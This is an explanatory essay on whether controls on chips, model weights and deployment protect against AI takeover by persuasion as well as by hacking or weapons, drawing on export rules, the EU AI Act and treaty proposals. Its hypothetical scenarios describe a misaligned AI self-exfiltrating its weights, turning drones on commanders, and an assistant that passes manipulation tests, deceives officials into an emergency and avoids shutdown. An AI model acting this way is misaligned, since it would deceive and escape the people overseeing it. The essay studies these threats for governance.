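# Do controls on compute, model weights and deployment protect against AI takeover by persuasion as well as by cyberattack or weapons?

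## The controls, the three routes, and what it means for a control to cover a route

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains so much power over human affairs that people can no longer take it back. Discussions of takeover usually assume the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Many proposals for preventing an AI takeover act early, by controlling the chips that train and run AI systems, the files that hold a finished system, or the terms on which its developer releases it. These upstream controls are attractive because a government that can stop a company from building a dangerous system does not have to guess what the system would have done.

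The guess still matters because the imagined takeovers use different means. An AI that breaks into computer networks needs computers to work from, while one that gains power by persuading people may need little more than an audience. Controls on hardware could therefore work well against the first and poorly against the second, though researchers disagree about whether this is so.

### From training run to running model

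A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and most software agents, is a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training gives them useful values. A computer runs the model on a stretch of text to predict the next token (the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word), compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Post-training, a further round that takes much less compute, then shapes how the model behaves, including how it answers questions and which requests it declines.

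Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with this file and enough chips can run the model, and the file is easy to copy. Some developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall once other people have downloaded them.

Running a model means feeding it text and computing its output one token at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development (design, training and enhancement) and deployment, when many copies may run at once. Within development, training uses the most compute, which is the processing power that specialized chips supply.

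Engineers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token of training text, and running the model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token it reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP. The developer needs that compute only once, while the operator needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for every token. The model would have to process 45 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it. Running a finished model may therefore stay far below a compute limit that would stop a training run.

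### Why governments can reach chips

AI development draws on data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms, like trained models, are intangible and easy to share, so they are hard for governments to control. Compute relies on chips, which are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make them governable.

The first property is detectability. Large-scale training and deployment often take thousands of specialized chips in one data center, which draws a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. Chips are also excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply them, and quantifiable, because an inspector can measure and verify how much computing power a buyer has. Finally, their supply chain is very concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to the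 paper, these properties together let policymakers see who is developing what, steer resources toward some projects and away from others, and enforce rules.

Sastry and colleagues do not claim that this is enough. They list narrow models that have dangerous capabilities but need little compute as a limit of compute governance, and they say that specialized military AI, a small-scale use, probably calls for other measures. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from governance entirely, to protect privacy and ordinary commerce.

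Chips are detectable in bulk, but a single server in an office is almost undetectable. Compute is also quantifiable, so an inspector can measure how much a customer uses, but that measurement doesn't show what the compute is used for. The case for governing AI through chips therefore depends on the dangerous capability taking a lot of compute to create or use, which may or may not be true of persuasion.

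### The controls in force in December 2026

Upstream controls can apply when someone sells or rents out chips, when a developer trains a model, when someone tries to buy or steal the weights, and when an operator deploys the model. The law regulates chip sales and rentals extensively but deployment only lightly.

According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a summary for companies, US export law already required a license before November 2026 to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to ship them anywhere in the world to firms headquartered in China and certain other states. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules, considers sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, so exporters may be able to get a license (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported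 to China*, 2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American users.

Until recently, a firm that could not buy chips could rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, restricts this. The rule requires a license when the supplier knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or "Country Group D:5". That group consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule uses "SI" (Super Intelligence) where other writers use "AI", because an executive order prescribes the term. It does not indicate how capable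 a system is.

The duty still applies after the chips are sold. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner or operator of a foreign data center needs authorization if it later starts to serve such customers, even if they rent through an intermediary. Exporters must also obtain records of how the data center checks who owns its customers.

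"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP, at one data center or across several linked ones. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the threshold notably low because an earlier American rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a license.

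Data centers that served such customers before the rule have 90 days to obtain a license, which works out to February 17, 2027. Those that miss the deadline risk "future export restrictions" under the rule, and a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint adds fines, criminal charges and a place on a trade blacklist. The rule's legal basis is less firm than these penalties suggest, because the Bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations and, as WilmerHale points out, had asked Congress for a law to change that. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed such a bill; it has not become law.

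The rule's exemption is narrower than the one the same Wall Street Journal report describes, which is for social media and other commercial purposes. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", and the definition that WilmerHale quotes covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that generates new content does not qualify, so a social media company cannot use the exemption to train a chatbot on its rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the exemption by saying that recommenders "do not pose the same national security threat". That may be right for weapons research, but it is less obvious for influence, since a recommender determines which posts millions of people see. Still, a ranking tool on its own does not compose arguments, so the exemption leaves a modest gap for an AI that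 persuades.

The main legal threshold for training runs is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. These duties began to apply in August 2025. A developer that accepts them may train as large a model as it likes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including how many people use it. The United States required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement.

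The European threshold measures the total computation used in training, while the American one measures the rate at which chips can compute. Chips at the American threshold of 12,000,000 TPP perform about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second at their peak. If a training run keeps them at 40 percent of that speed, it reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about thirteen months. A developer could therefore train a model that meets the European threshold without exceeding the American one.

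*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) says that the "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025 put new US export controls on advanced models whose developers keep the weights private, to keep such models from malicious actors. Four months later, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule removed most of it, including the export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Weights are now protected mainly by the developer's own security, which the AI Act makes a legal duty for the largest models. None of these measures applies to weights that a developer has already published.

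With deployment controls, an operator limits who may use a working model and which tools and network connections it has, and decides whether it stays in service. In December 2026 these controls come mostly from company policy. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

### Whom the rules were written against

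The November rule lists the threats that motivated it: more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, algorithmic theft, and "weaponized disinformation". Its drafters plainly had influence operations in mind as well as hacking and weapons, but in each case they pictured a hostile government or company using an AI as a tool.

The license requirement therefore depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. An American developer can train a model of any size in Texas for its own use without triggering the rule, whatever goals the model turns out to have. The customer checks could in principle hinder a runaway model that tried to rent chips under a false name, but they screen for Chinese or Russian owners, so a shell company with an innocuous parent would pass.

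European rules fit the takeover problem somewhat better. The AI Act's preamble mentions failures of human control among the risks of large models, and developers who sign the accompanying code of practice agree to assess both loss of control and harmful manipulation. These duties to examine and reduce risk leave the developer in control of the chips, the weights and deployment, so their value against a misaligned model depends a good deal on whether the developer can recognize that the model is misaligned.

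Existing laws are a poor guide to what upstream controls could do against takeover. They show that states can count chips and license their use, but a regime designed for misalignment would apply the same measures to domestic developers too. Some proposals go much further, up to a halt on large training runs.

### Three routes to power

It is useful to sort takeover scenarios by the main means through which the AI gains power.

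On the persuasion-led route, a model gains power by influencing people. Suppose a model advises thousands of officials and keeps millions of other people company at home. It gives good advice for several years and uses the trust it earns to argue for a larger role. A ministry lets it draft budgets and later approve them. Voters who rely on it favor politicians who defend it. When a few engineers propose switching it off, no one in authority wants to, and the model has reached this position without breaking into anything or hurting anyone.

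In the cyber-led route, a model finds a flaw in the software that separates it from the internet, copies its weights to servers it has broken into, and from there breaks into the systems that control power grids and banks. It can then black out a city that resists it, and its developer can shut down only one of its many copies.

A weapons-led takeover depends on physical force. For example, a model that plans missions for a large fleet of armed drones could turn the drones on their commanders, then deter everyone else by threatening to attack again. A takeover that used engineered disease instead of drones would also count as weapons-led.

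An actual attempt would probably mix these routes. Someone has to put the drones under the model's command, and the model may have persuaded them to do it. A break-in often starts with an employee who believes a false email. Each label refers to the decisive means of takeover. In the third scenario, that means is the drones, because the model could not take over without them.

### When a control covers a route

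A takeover by any route must pass through four stages. First, someone creates a model with the necessary skill. The model then becomes able to act on the world, and acts at sufficient scale. Finally, it keeps its gains when people try to reverse them. The requirements for each stage differ by route.

| Stage | Persuasion-led | Cyber-led | Weapons-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable model is created | Skill at argument and at reading people | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software | Skill in engineering, biology or military planning |
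| It becomes able to act | People who talk with it | Tools for running code, and a network connection | Machines or materials, or people who have them |
| It acts at scale | Many conversations, or a few with powerful people | Many intrusions at once, and chips to run them on | Production and delivery of weapons |
| It holds what it gained | Continued support from those who could remove it | Footholds that defenders cannot clear, and chips to run on | Force enough to deter or survive a counterattack |

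A control covers a route only if it can withhold something that at least one of these stages needs. Blocking one stage is enough because the route depends on all four. For example, a control that reliably keeps anyone from creating a sufficiently capable model does not also have to block the other three stages.

A stage does not need what a control withholds if the model or its developer can get the same thing elsewhere, so the control does not cover the route through that stage. A ban on sending chips to a developer fails this test if the developer can smuggle them in, and a limit on new training runs fails it if a published model already has the skill. A control may also make a stage slower or more expensive without making it impossible. This delay can be very valuable if people use the time, but it leaves the route open, even if it lasts five years.

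Coverage can also depend on who built the model. If a system attempting a persuasion-led takeover comes from a Chinese company that trains on rented chips in Malaysia, the November rule can withhold some of the compute needed to train it. Whether that counts as coverage depends on how much compute the persuasive skill takes to train and what other chips the company can find. If the same system comes from an American company that trains on its own chips in the United States, the rule can't withhold anything at any of the four stages.

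## The case that strict upstream controls reach every route

Several groups have drafted regimes that are stricter than the November rule and would apply the same limits to everyone, including American developers. They argue that governments can stop a dangerous AI by limiting training and controlling the chips, regardless of how it would have tried to take over.

### The training argument and the shutdown argument

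The training argument starts from the fact that every route needs a capable model. If nobody trains a model that can take power, no such model exists to persuade a minister or break into a power grid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is a leading advocate of this view. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement says that if "anyone, anywhere" creates superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe.

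In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject the more familiar policy of building defenses against each kind of attack. They argue that some technologies favor the attacker, and that even where defenders win in the end, their defenses may come too late. Superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, may also bring technologies that nobody has thought of defending against. Their examples are advanced nanotechnology and "novel methods of psychological manipulation". If nobody can foresee which route an AI will take, it makes sense to act upstream, before it can take any of them.

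The shutdown argument applies to a model that already exists. A model that gains power through conversation needs chips to produce every word, just as a hacking model needs them for every intrusion, so whoever controls the chips can stop either one. This argument still works if developers misjudge what they have built, but it relies on people finding the chips and turning them off, which would be hard.

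### A cap on training and a register of chips

Drafts of a worldwide limit go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanied a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. The agreement by Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team is fuller and sets four numerical limits.

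| Limit | What happens above it | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP for a new training run | The run is illegal | The drafters expect danger only above this scale with current algorithms, and want a margin for better ones |
| 10^23 FLOP of further training for a model that predates the agreement | The run is illegal | Governments cannot stop people from using published models, but can stop large modifications |
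| 10^22 FLOP for any training run | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it | Hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of this size have so far looked harmless |
| 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one cluster | The chips must sit in a declared, monitored site | Few individuals own that many (they cost about $500,000 in 2025), and 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP |

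The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. A compute cap is crude, but regulators can apply it without deciding whether persuasion, hacking or biology is the skill to worry about.

A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits. Its members would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 chips and bring it into a declared site. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onward. At each site, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared work. If they still could not rule out illegal training, the operator would have to power down the chips.

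People could keep using existing models under the agreement, which would preserve the benefits of today's AI and make the agreement easier to accept. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could install cables that are too slow for training but fast enough to run models. An existing model that is persuasive could therefore still hold conversations with people.

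A cap on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a more recent MIRI paper, reports estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. At the top of that range, the same 27-fold drop would take less than a year.

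The agreement therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Enforcing this ban is harder than counting chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but acknowledges that some are not ready for use.

Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the agreement under the same title in July 2026. They still believed it would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that governments lack the political will to do so.

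### Metered licenses and sealed chips

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes much looser caps in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would limit the total compute behind any model's output to 10^27 FLOP, and an AI system's speed to 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. These reports would supply the figures for enforcing the caps and help show which developers qualify for lighter legal liability. Aguirre uses compute because regulators can measure and verify it. He calls it a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but thinks it can serve as a backstop.

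Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips. A metered license lets a chip do a set amount of computation to train or run models, after which the chip stops until a regulator renews the license. If each allowance is small, the operator has to renew often, and the regulator can switch a model off by not renewing. Chips could also carry a list of the other chips they may connect to, which would limit cluster size.

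With metering, a regulator could stop a persuasive model, but the caps would hardly restrain one. The training cap of 10^27 FLOP is a hundred times the European threshold. The speed cap of 10^20 FLOP per second is the peak output of about 100,000 H100s. By the rule of thumb of two FLOP per weight for each token, a model with 100 billion weights running at that speed could produce up to 500 million tokens a second, enough for tens of millions of conversations at once.

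Aguirre set the compute caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He doubts that a compute limit would prevent an artificial general intelligence (AGI) capable of disrupting civilization unless the limit were quite low. AGI roughly means AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. He therefore adds strict liability for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and licensing that requires developers to show that a system is safe. In his plan, protection against a persuasive AGI would come mainly from these rules, which depend on courts and regulators recognizing the danger.

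*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with numerical limits, and the highest cap on training is a thousand times the lowest. The training argument holds only if the cap is below the level at which a model could take power. The advocates agree that such a level exists but disagree about where it might be.

Under any of these caps, a country would want proof that its rivals were complying. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could provide it. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which could see all the data and instructions passing in and out of the chip. The processor would use a secret key to sign statements about the chip's work. Processors on many chips could combine their statements into one claim, for example that training a model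 took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or how the developer trained the model. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its key, and it could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip.

The same device could enforce rules by refusing to run large computations without a current license, or by blocking the chip if the owner skips a firmware update, which might be due every three months. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that only chosen chips can decrypt them. A stolen copy would then be useless on any other hardware, which would greatly strengthen the shutdown argument.

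On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and built-in enforcement are not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and places these three among the least mature. He cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and then another four years to spread widely. For most of the next decade, a strict regime would therefore have to rely on inspectors, cameras and power switches. Inspectors may be enough to catch large training runs at declared sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding such a run from them to taking off unseen by air-traffic control.

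### Whether a dangerous model already exists

Limits on training protect people only from models that nobody has trained yet. Scher and colleagues accept this, writing that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP limit by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments could not prevent people from using them.

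Their limit on further training would prevent large changes to an existing model but still allow specialized training. A developer needs no approval for training that uses less than 10^22 FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 billion more tokens, or some 12 billion words. A developer could use all of it to train the model on persuasive dialogue without telling anyone. The research ban would not stop a developer who used known methods.

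The advocates reply that today's models are too weak to take over by any route. Barnett would let existing systems keep running because they "are not catastrophically dangerous". This implies that a model would have to be far more capable than any today to gain power through persuasion. The advocates mostly assume this rather than argue for it. Scher and colleagues come closest to stating it when they list new methods of manipulation among the things superintelligence might make possible.

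Changing a voter's opinion on one question is much easier than getting generals, judges and rival politicians to give up power, and then keeping them from taking it back while others warn them. A model attempting a takeover by persuasion would have to plan over years, keep its stories consistent across thousands of listeners, and recover when someone exposed it. These general abilities would probably improve along with a model's skill at science or programming. If so, a cap that limits general ability also limits persuasion strong enough for a takeover, even if weaker persuasion is already easy.

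But persuasion can also work slowly, without the extraordinary arguments assumed in the reply. The model in the earlier ministry example relied on years of good advice. Wide use over a long time may partly make up for a lack of persuasive skill. How far it can is unclear and depends partly on how much that skill rises with training compute.

Barnett's definitions exclude this slower danger. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help build another model that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that people merely come to depend on meets none of these conditions. Yet he lists dependence on AI, including attachment to AI companions, among the developments that could make it politically difficult for governments to restrain AI.

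He also writes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off catastrophically dangerous AI development on its own, so governments should act early instead of waiting for clear evidence. The same uncertainty applies to models already in service, but he doesn't call for the same caution about them. A government could order companies to withdraw the models whose weights they have kept private. The advocates prefer to leave those models running, partly because losing them would turn people against the agreement, and this may well be the right choice.

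### Finding the chips and switching them off

If the advocates are wrong about existing models, they still have the shutdown argument, which is strongest for declared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown there as reliable even when every subtler form of monitoring fails, because the operator can cut the power to all the chips from a single point. That would stop a model that runs only in such data centers, whether it was persuading people or breaking into networks.

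Not every chip is in such a place. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain untraced. Satellites can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

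A hidden site could also undermine the training argument. A site with 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about a month. A single run at the limit would probably not be a disaster, because the drafters set it well below the level they fear. The same site would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but a site with 10,000 chips would need only ten months. Small hidden sites are therefore a moderate problem for the training cap, as long as the research ban holds.

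They are a much bigger problem for shutdown because, according to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. The agreement lets a cluster of 16 H100s, which has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, operate without monitoring. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1,000 gigabytes, so one of them could fit on such a cluster. That copy could reach only a limited number of people at a time, but persuading a few well-chosen officials might be enough.

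Shutdown gives little protection against a model that has escaped or whose developer has published it, and the advocates do not claim otherwise. For these cases they rely on the training argument. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, and he calls verified deletion of a trained model an unsolved problem. Ordinary training already leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, and a developer who wanted to keep one would be well placed to do so. Barnett argues that "it would be far less costly to avoid training dangerous models at all".

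Even where the chips are known, someone still has to order the shutdown and have grounds for it. Under the agreement, operators must power chips down when inspectors cannot rule out prohibited activity, such as illegal training. An existing model can persuade people from a declared site without breaking any rule. Barnett would monitor how people run models if dangerous ones appeared, either by looking for forbidden work such as weapons design or by allowing only approved models on the chips. Looking for forbidden work would probably miss persuasion, because a manipulative conversation can look like a helpful one. Allowing only approved models would cover persuasion, as long as the approvers can tell which models are safe.

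The rules for ordering a shutdown also affect how well a regime withstands a persuasive AI. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both consent before their joint council acts, and either can veto the decisions of its technical staff. A single government that had come to trust the model could therefore keep the coalition from stopping it, though the other could still close data centers on its own soil. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. To keep running, an AI would then have to win over every key holder rather than one government. Metered licenses help in a similar way, because the model stops unless someone renews its permission. Both the shared keys and the meters depend on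 hardware that nobody has yet deployed for this purpose.

Even a well-designed regime gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries. As compute grows during the pause, a country that secretly breaks the agreement needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other has less time to respond. In his worked example, cooperation can last for almost 19 months. This rises to 25.5 months if both sides also do matching safety research that each can verify, and to nearly 32 if the cost of monitoring is also halved. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Scher and colleagues want a pause that could last for decades. To slow the growth of compute, their draft lets the coalition limit how many new chips the world makes each year.

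## The case that persuasion falls outside the controls

The opposing view is that once people are talking to a model, it can gain power through them, because they will give it anything that a regulator tries to keep from it.

### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A deployed model already has an audience, which may run to millions of people.
2. Talking to people takes little running compute.
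3. Persuasion takes no laboratory, no special materials and no break-in.
4. The people a model wins over can supply whatever it lacks, including money, access, authority and hardware.
5. A persuasive model therefore needs nothing that upstream controls withhold.

Anyone with the usage figures can check the claims about audience and running compute. The claim that persuasion takes no laboratory or break-in is true almost by definition, since a takeover that depended on either would count as weapons-led or cyber-led.

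Any estimate of what followers would supply rests partly on judgment. People hand money to impostors they trust. The FBI put losses from business email scams at $2.9 billion in 2023, as Puri notes in *Small models, big threats* (2026). Handing over an army is a much larger step, and no experiment can show whether followers would take that step.

The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. The premises start with a model already in service and leave out its training, so the argument has to assume that a sufficiently persuasive model already exists or that a developer could train one under any compute cap. The argument further assumes that the model has an audience, but the deployer provides that audience and can take it away. The model also needs some chips to run, even if it needs only a few.

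### Where the argument came from

Daniel Kokotajlo raised an early version of this worry in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He suggested that software for changing minds could become powerful well before AI matches people in every area. He had in mind recommendation feeds, chatbots and programs that coach a human persuader. A system with records of millions of conversations can learn which approach works on which kind of listener, while a human propagandist has to guess from slow, unreliable feedback.

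He expected slow progress, improving defenses and a modest decline in society's ability to reason together, and did not predict that an AI would gain power through persuasion. He later called the word "takeover" in the post's subtitle a mistake. But in the same discussion he described such a takeover. The soldiers, engineers and managers would all be human, and an outsider would see one group of people conquering the others, but the AI that the conquerors obeyed would be in charge. His scenario rests on the premise that followers supply what the AI lacks.

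In 2021, Beth Barnes gave a reason to expect chatbots to be more persuasive than propaganda. Short contact with a stranger rarely changes how people act on important matters, and she thought people had evolved this resistance because those who were easily manipulated would have fared badly. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but they can spend time with only a few people. An AI companion or assistant can spend hours a day with each of its users.

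Barnes also thought developers could train persuasion earlier than long-term planning, because they can see within minutes or days whether a listener has changed their mind. She still rated the separate danger from persuasion at roughly a tenth of the danger from more standard alignment failures. She reasoned that manipulation is only one of the methods available to an AI that can plan better than any human strategist.

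Both writers worried mainly about public debate and about the people and ideologies that would use these tools. The case against upstream controls combines their premises with a claim about compute. Persuasion is now also discussed as a route to takeover in its own right. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI that combines social engineering with long-term planning, with the caveat that nobody can predict exactly how a takeover would unfold.

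### One takeover, stage by stage

Suppose an American company trains a general assistant and sells it to the public and the government of a mid-sized democracy. The model is misaligned, but nobody notices. Its goals are to stay in service and to have more say in decisions.

A chip regulator has the most power before the model exists, since a strict enough cap on compute would have stopped the company from training it. The export rule of November 2026 doesn't apply, because the company trains in its own country. The company's security team protects the weights against theft, but nobody is trying to steal them, and the model doesn't need to escape. The company could test the model for manipulation before release, but a model that manipulates patiently would probably pass.

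The model becomes able to act when the company releases it. At that point the company could withhold public access, memory of earlier conversations and contracts with ministries, but these are much of what customers pay for. Training the model to refuse manipulative requests would preserve these features but protect less. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* tested whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things when someone asks them to. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, produced empathic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS. The paper also warns that attackers can get past existing safeguards, for example by training the model further. Even a model that refused every manipulative request would do little to prevent this scenario, because nobody asks the assistant to manipulate anyone.

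Over the next four years the assistant gives good advice and learns which users depend on it. They include the president's chief of staff, the general who commands the troops around the capital, and the owner of a television network. During a period of unrest, it tells each one that the other two already favor a long state of emergency. A chip regulator would see only ordinary use. The deployer could have kept the conversations separate, so that nothing the model learned from the general could shape what it told the network owner. The deployer could also have reviewed the logs, but might not have recognized the danger. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, some misuse shows up only across many sessions, and some is hard to distinguish from lawful lobbying.

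After the emergency begins, the company's engineers finally notice the pattern and propose to withdraw the model. The president, who now relies on it, sends soldiers to the local data center and orders the company to keep it running. Until that order, the company could have switched the model off. Weight security becomes relevant for the first time after the order. If the weights decrypt only on approved chips, the government cannot just copy the file to its own machines. But it already controls a data center full of approved chips, so the model will keep running there even if Washington refuses to sell the government more.

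In this scenario, the chip regulator has one good opportunity to intervene, before training, while the deployer has several. Persuasion therefore falls only partly outside the controls. Once the model is in service, controls on chips and weights mostly don't restrict persuasion, but limits on deployment still can, if the deployer sees a reason to use them and accepts the lost business.

### Current controls and possible controls

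The argument has a weak version, that current controls don't cover persuasion, and a strong version, that no feasible upstream control could.

Good evidence supports the weak version. The American rules screen for foreign owners, and the European rules don't forbid any training runs. Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated how much computing power disinformation botnets, voice-cloning fraud and similar schemes would need, modeling each on a historical case. He found that consumer hardware would be enough for nearly all of them. But these schemes are the work of human criminals and propagandists, and they fall far short of a takeover. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully proved that the small models he assumed, with fewer than 30 billion weights, could carry them out.

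If governments lowered their compute thresholds enough to catch such campaigns, they would also block ordinary work by organizations such as hospitals and carmakers. Puri measured the compute used for ordinary tasks, including protein-structure prediction, call-center transcription and object recognition for self-driving cars, and every one took more than any of the campaigns.

This partly supports the strong version, but it concerns only limits on hardware that runs small models. A cap on training instead prevents a more capable model from being built, without restricting the call center. The strong version holds only if such a cap would fail too.

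Whether the strong version can be true depends on what "feasible" means. MIRI's drafters admit that governments lack the political will for the agreement they propose. If that makes a strict cap infeasible, the cap is as infeasible against hacking and weapons as it is against persuasion. If "feasible" means technically possible, the strong version is false for a private model that its developer can still withdraw. It is also false for a model that nobody has trained yet, provided that persuading well enough for a takeover requires more compute than the cap allows. It can therefore be true only if a model with published weights, or one that a developer could train under the lowest enforceable cap, is persuasive enough for a takeover.

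### Whether influence over people is enough

An AI could have many sincere followers and still fail to take power, because a movement must win an election, take over an institution or win a fight. Critics of the persuasion argument can accept all its claims about inexpensive AI conversation and still doubt that followers would give the AI control of a state.

The history of coups suggests that seizing power may take very few followers. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts about 530 coups and attempted coups between 1950 and roughly 2016, and about half of those in the 1970s succeeded. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Some governments have fallen without a formal military intervention. President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines lost office in 2001 after protests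 and after army commanders said they would no longer follow his orders.

Small groups can win coups because most officers wait to see who is winning. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and concluded that officers join the side they expect their colleagues to join, whatever their own politics. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reviews his evidence, including the Soviet coup attempt of 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who lost confidence and called off their attack on the parliament.

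An AI adviser that many officers trust would be well placed to mislead them about whether a coup has succeeded. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a group of officers hacks the AI system that most of the military uses for strategic advice, then has it tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded. A misaligned adviser could send the same message without being hacked.

Luttwak (2016) writes in *Coup d'État* that a coup "requires guns as an aid to persuasion", but rarely succeeds if the plotters use them much. He describes how South Korea merged its three military security organizations in 1977, under American pressure. Two years later, after the assassination of President Park Chung Hee, the merged organization's commander, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to seize power, with no rival force left to restrain him. An AI that had won Chun's trust would have needed few other allies to take power.

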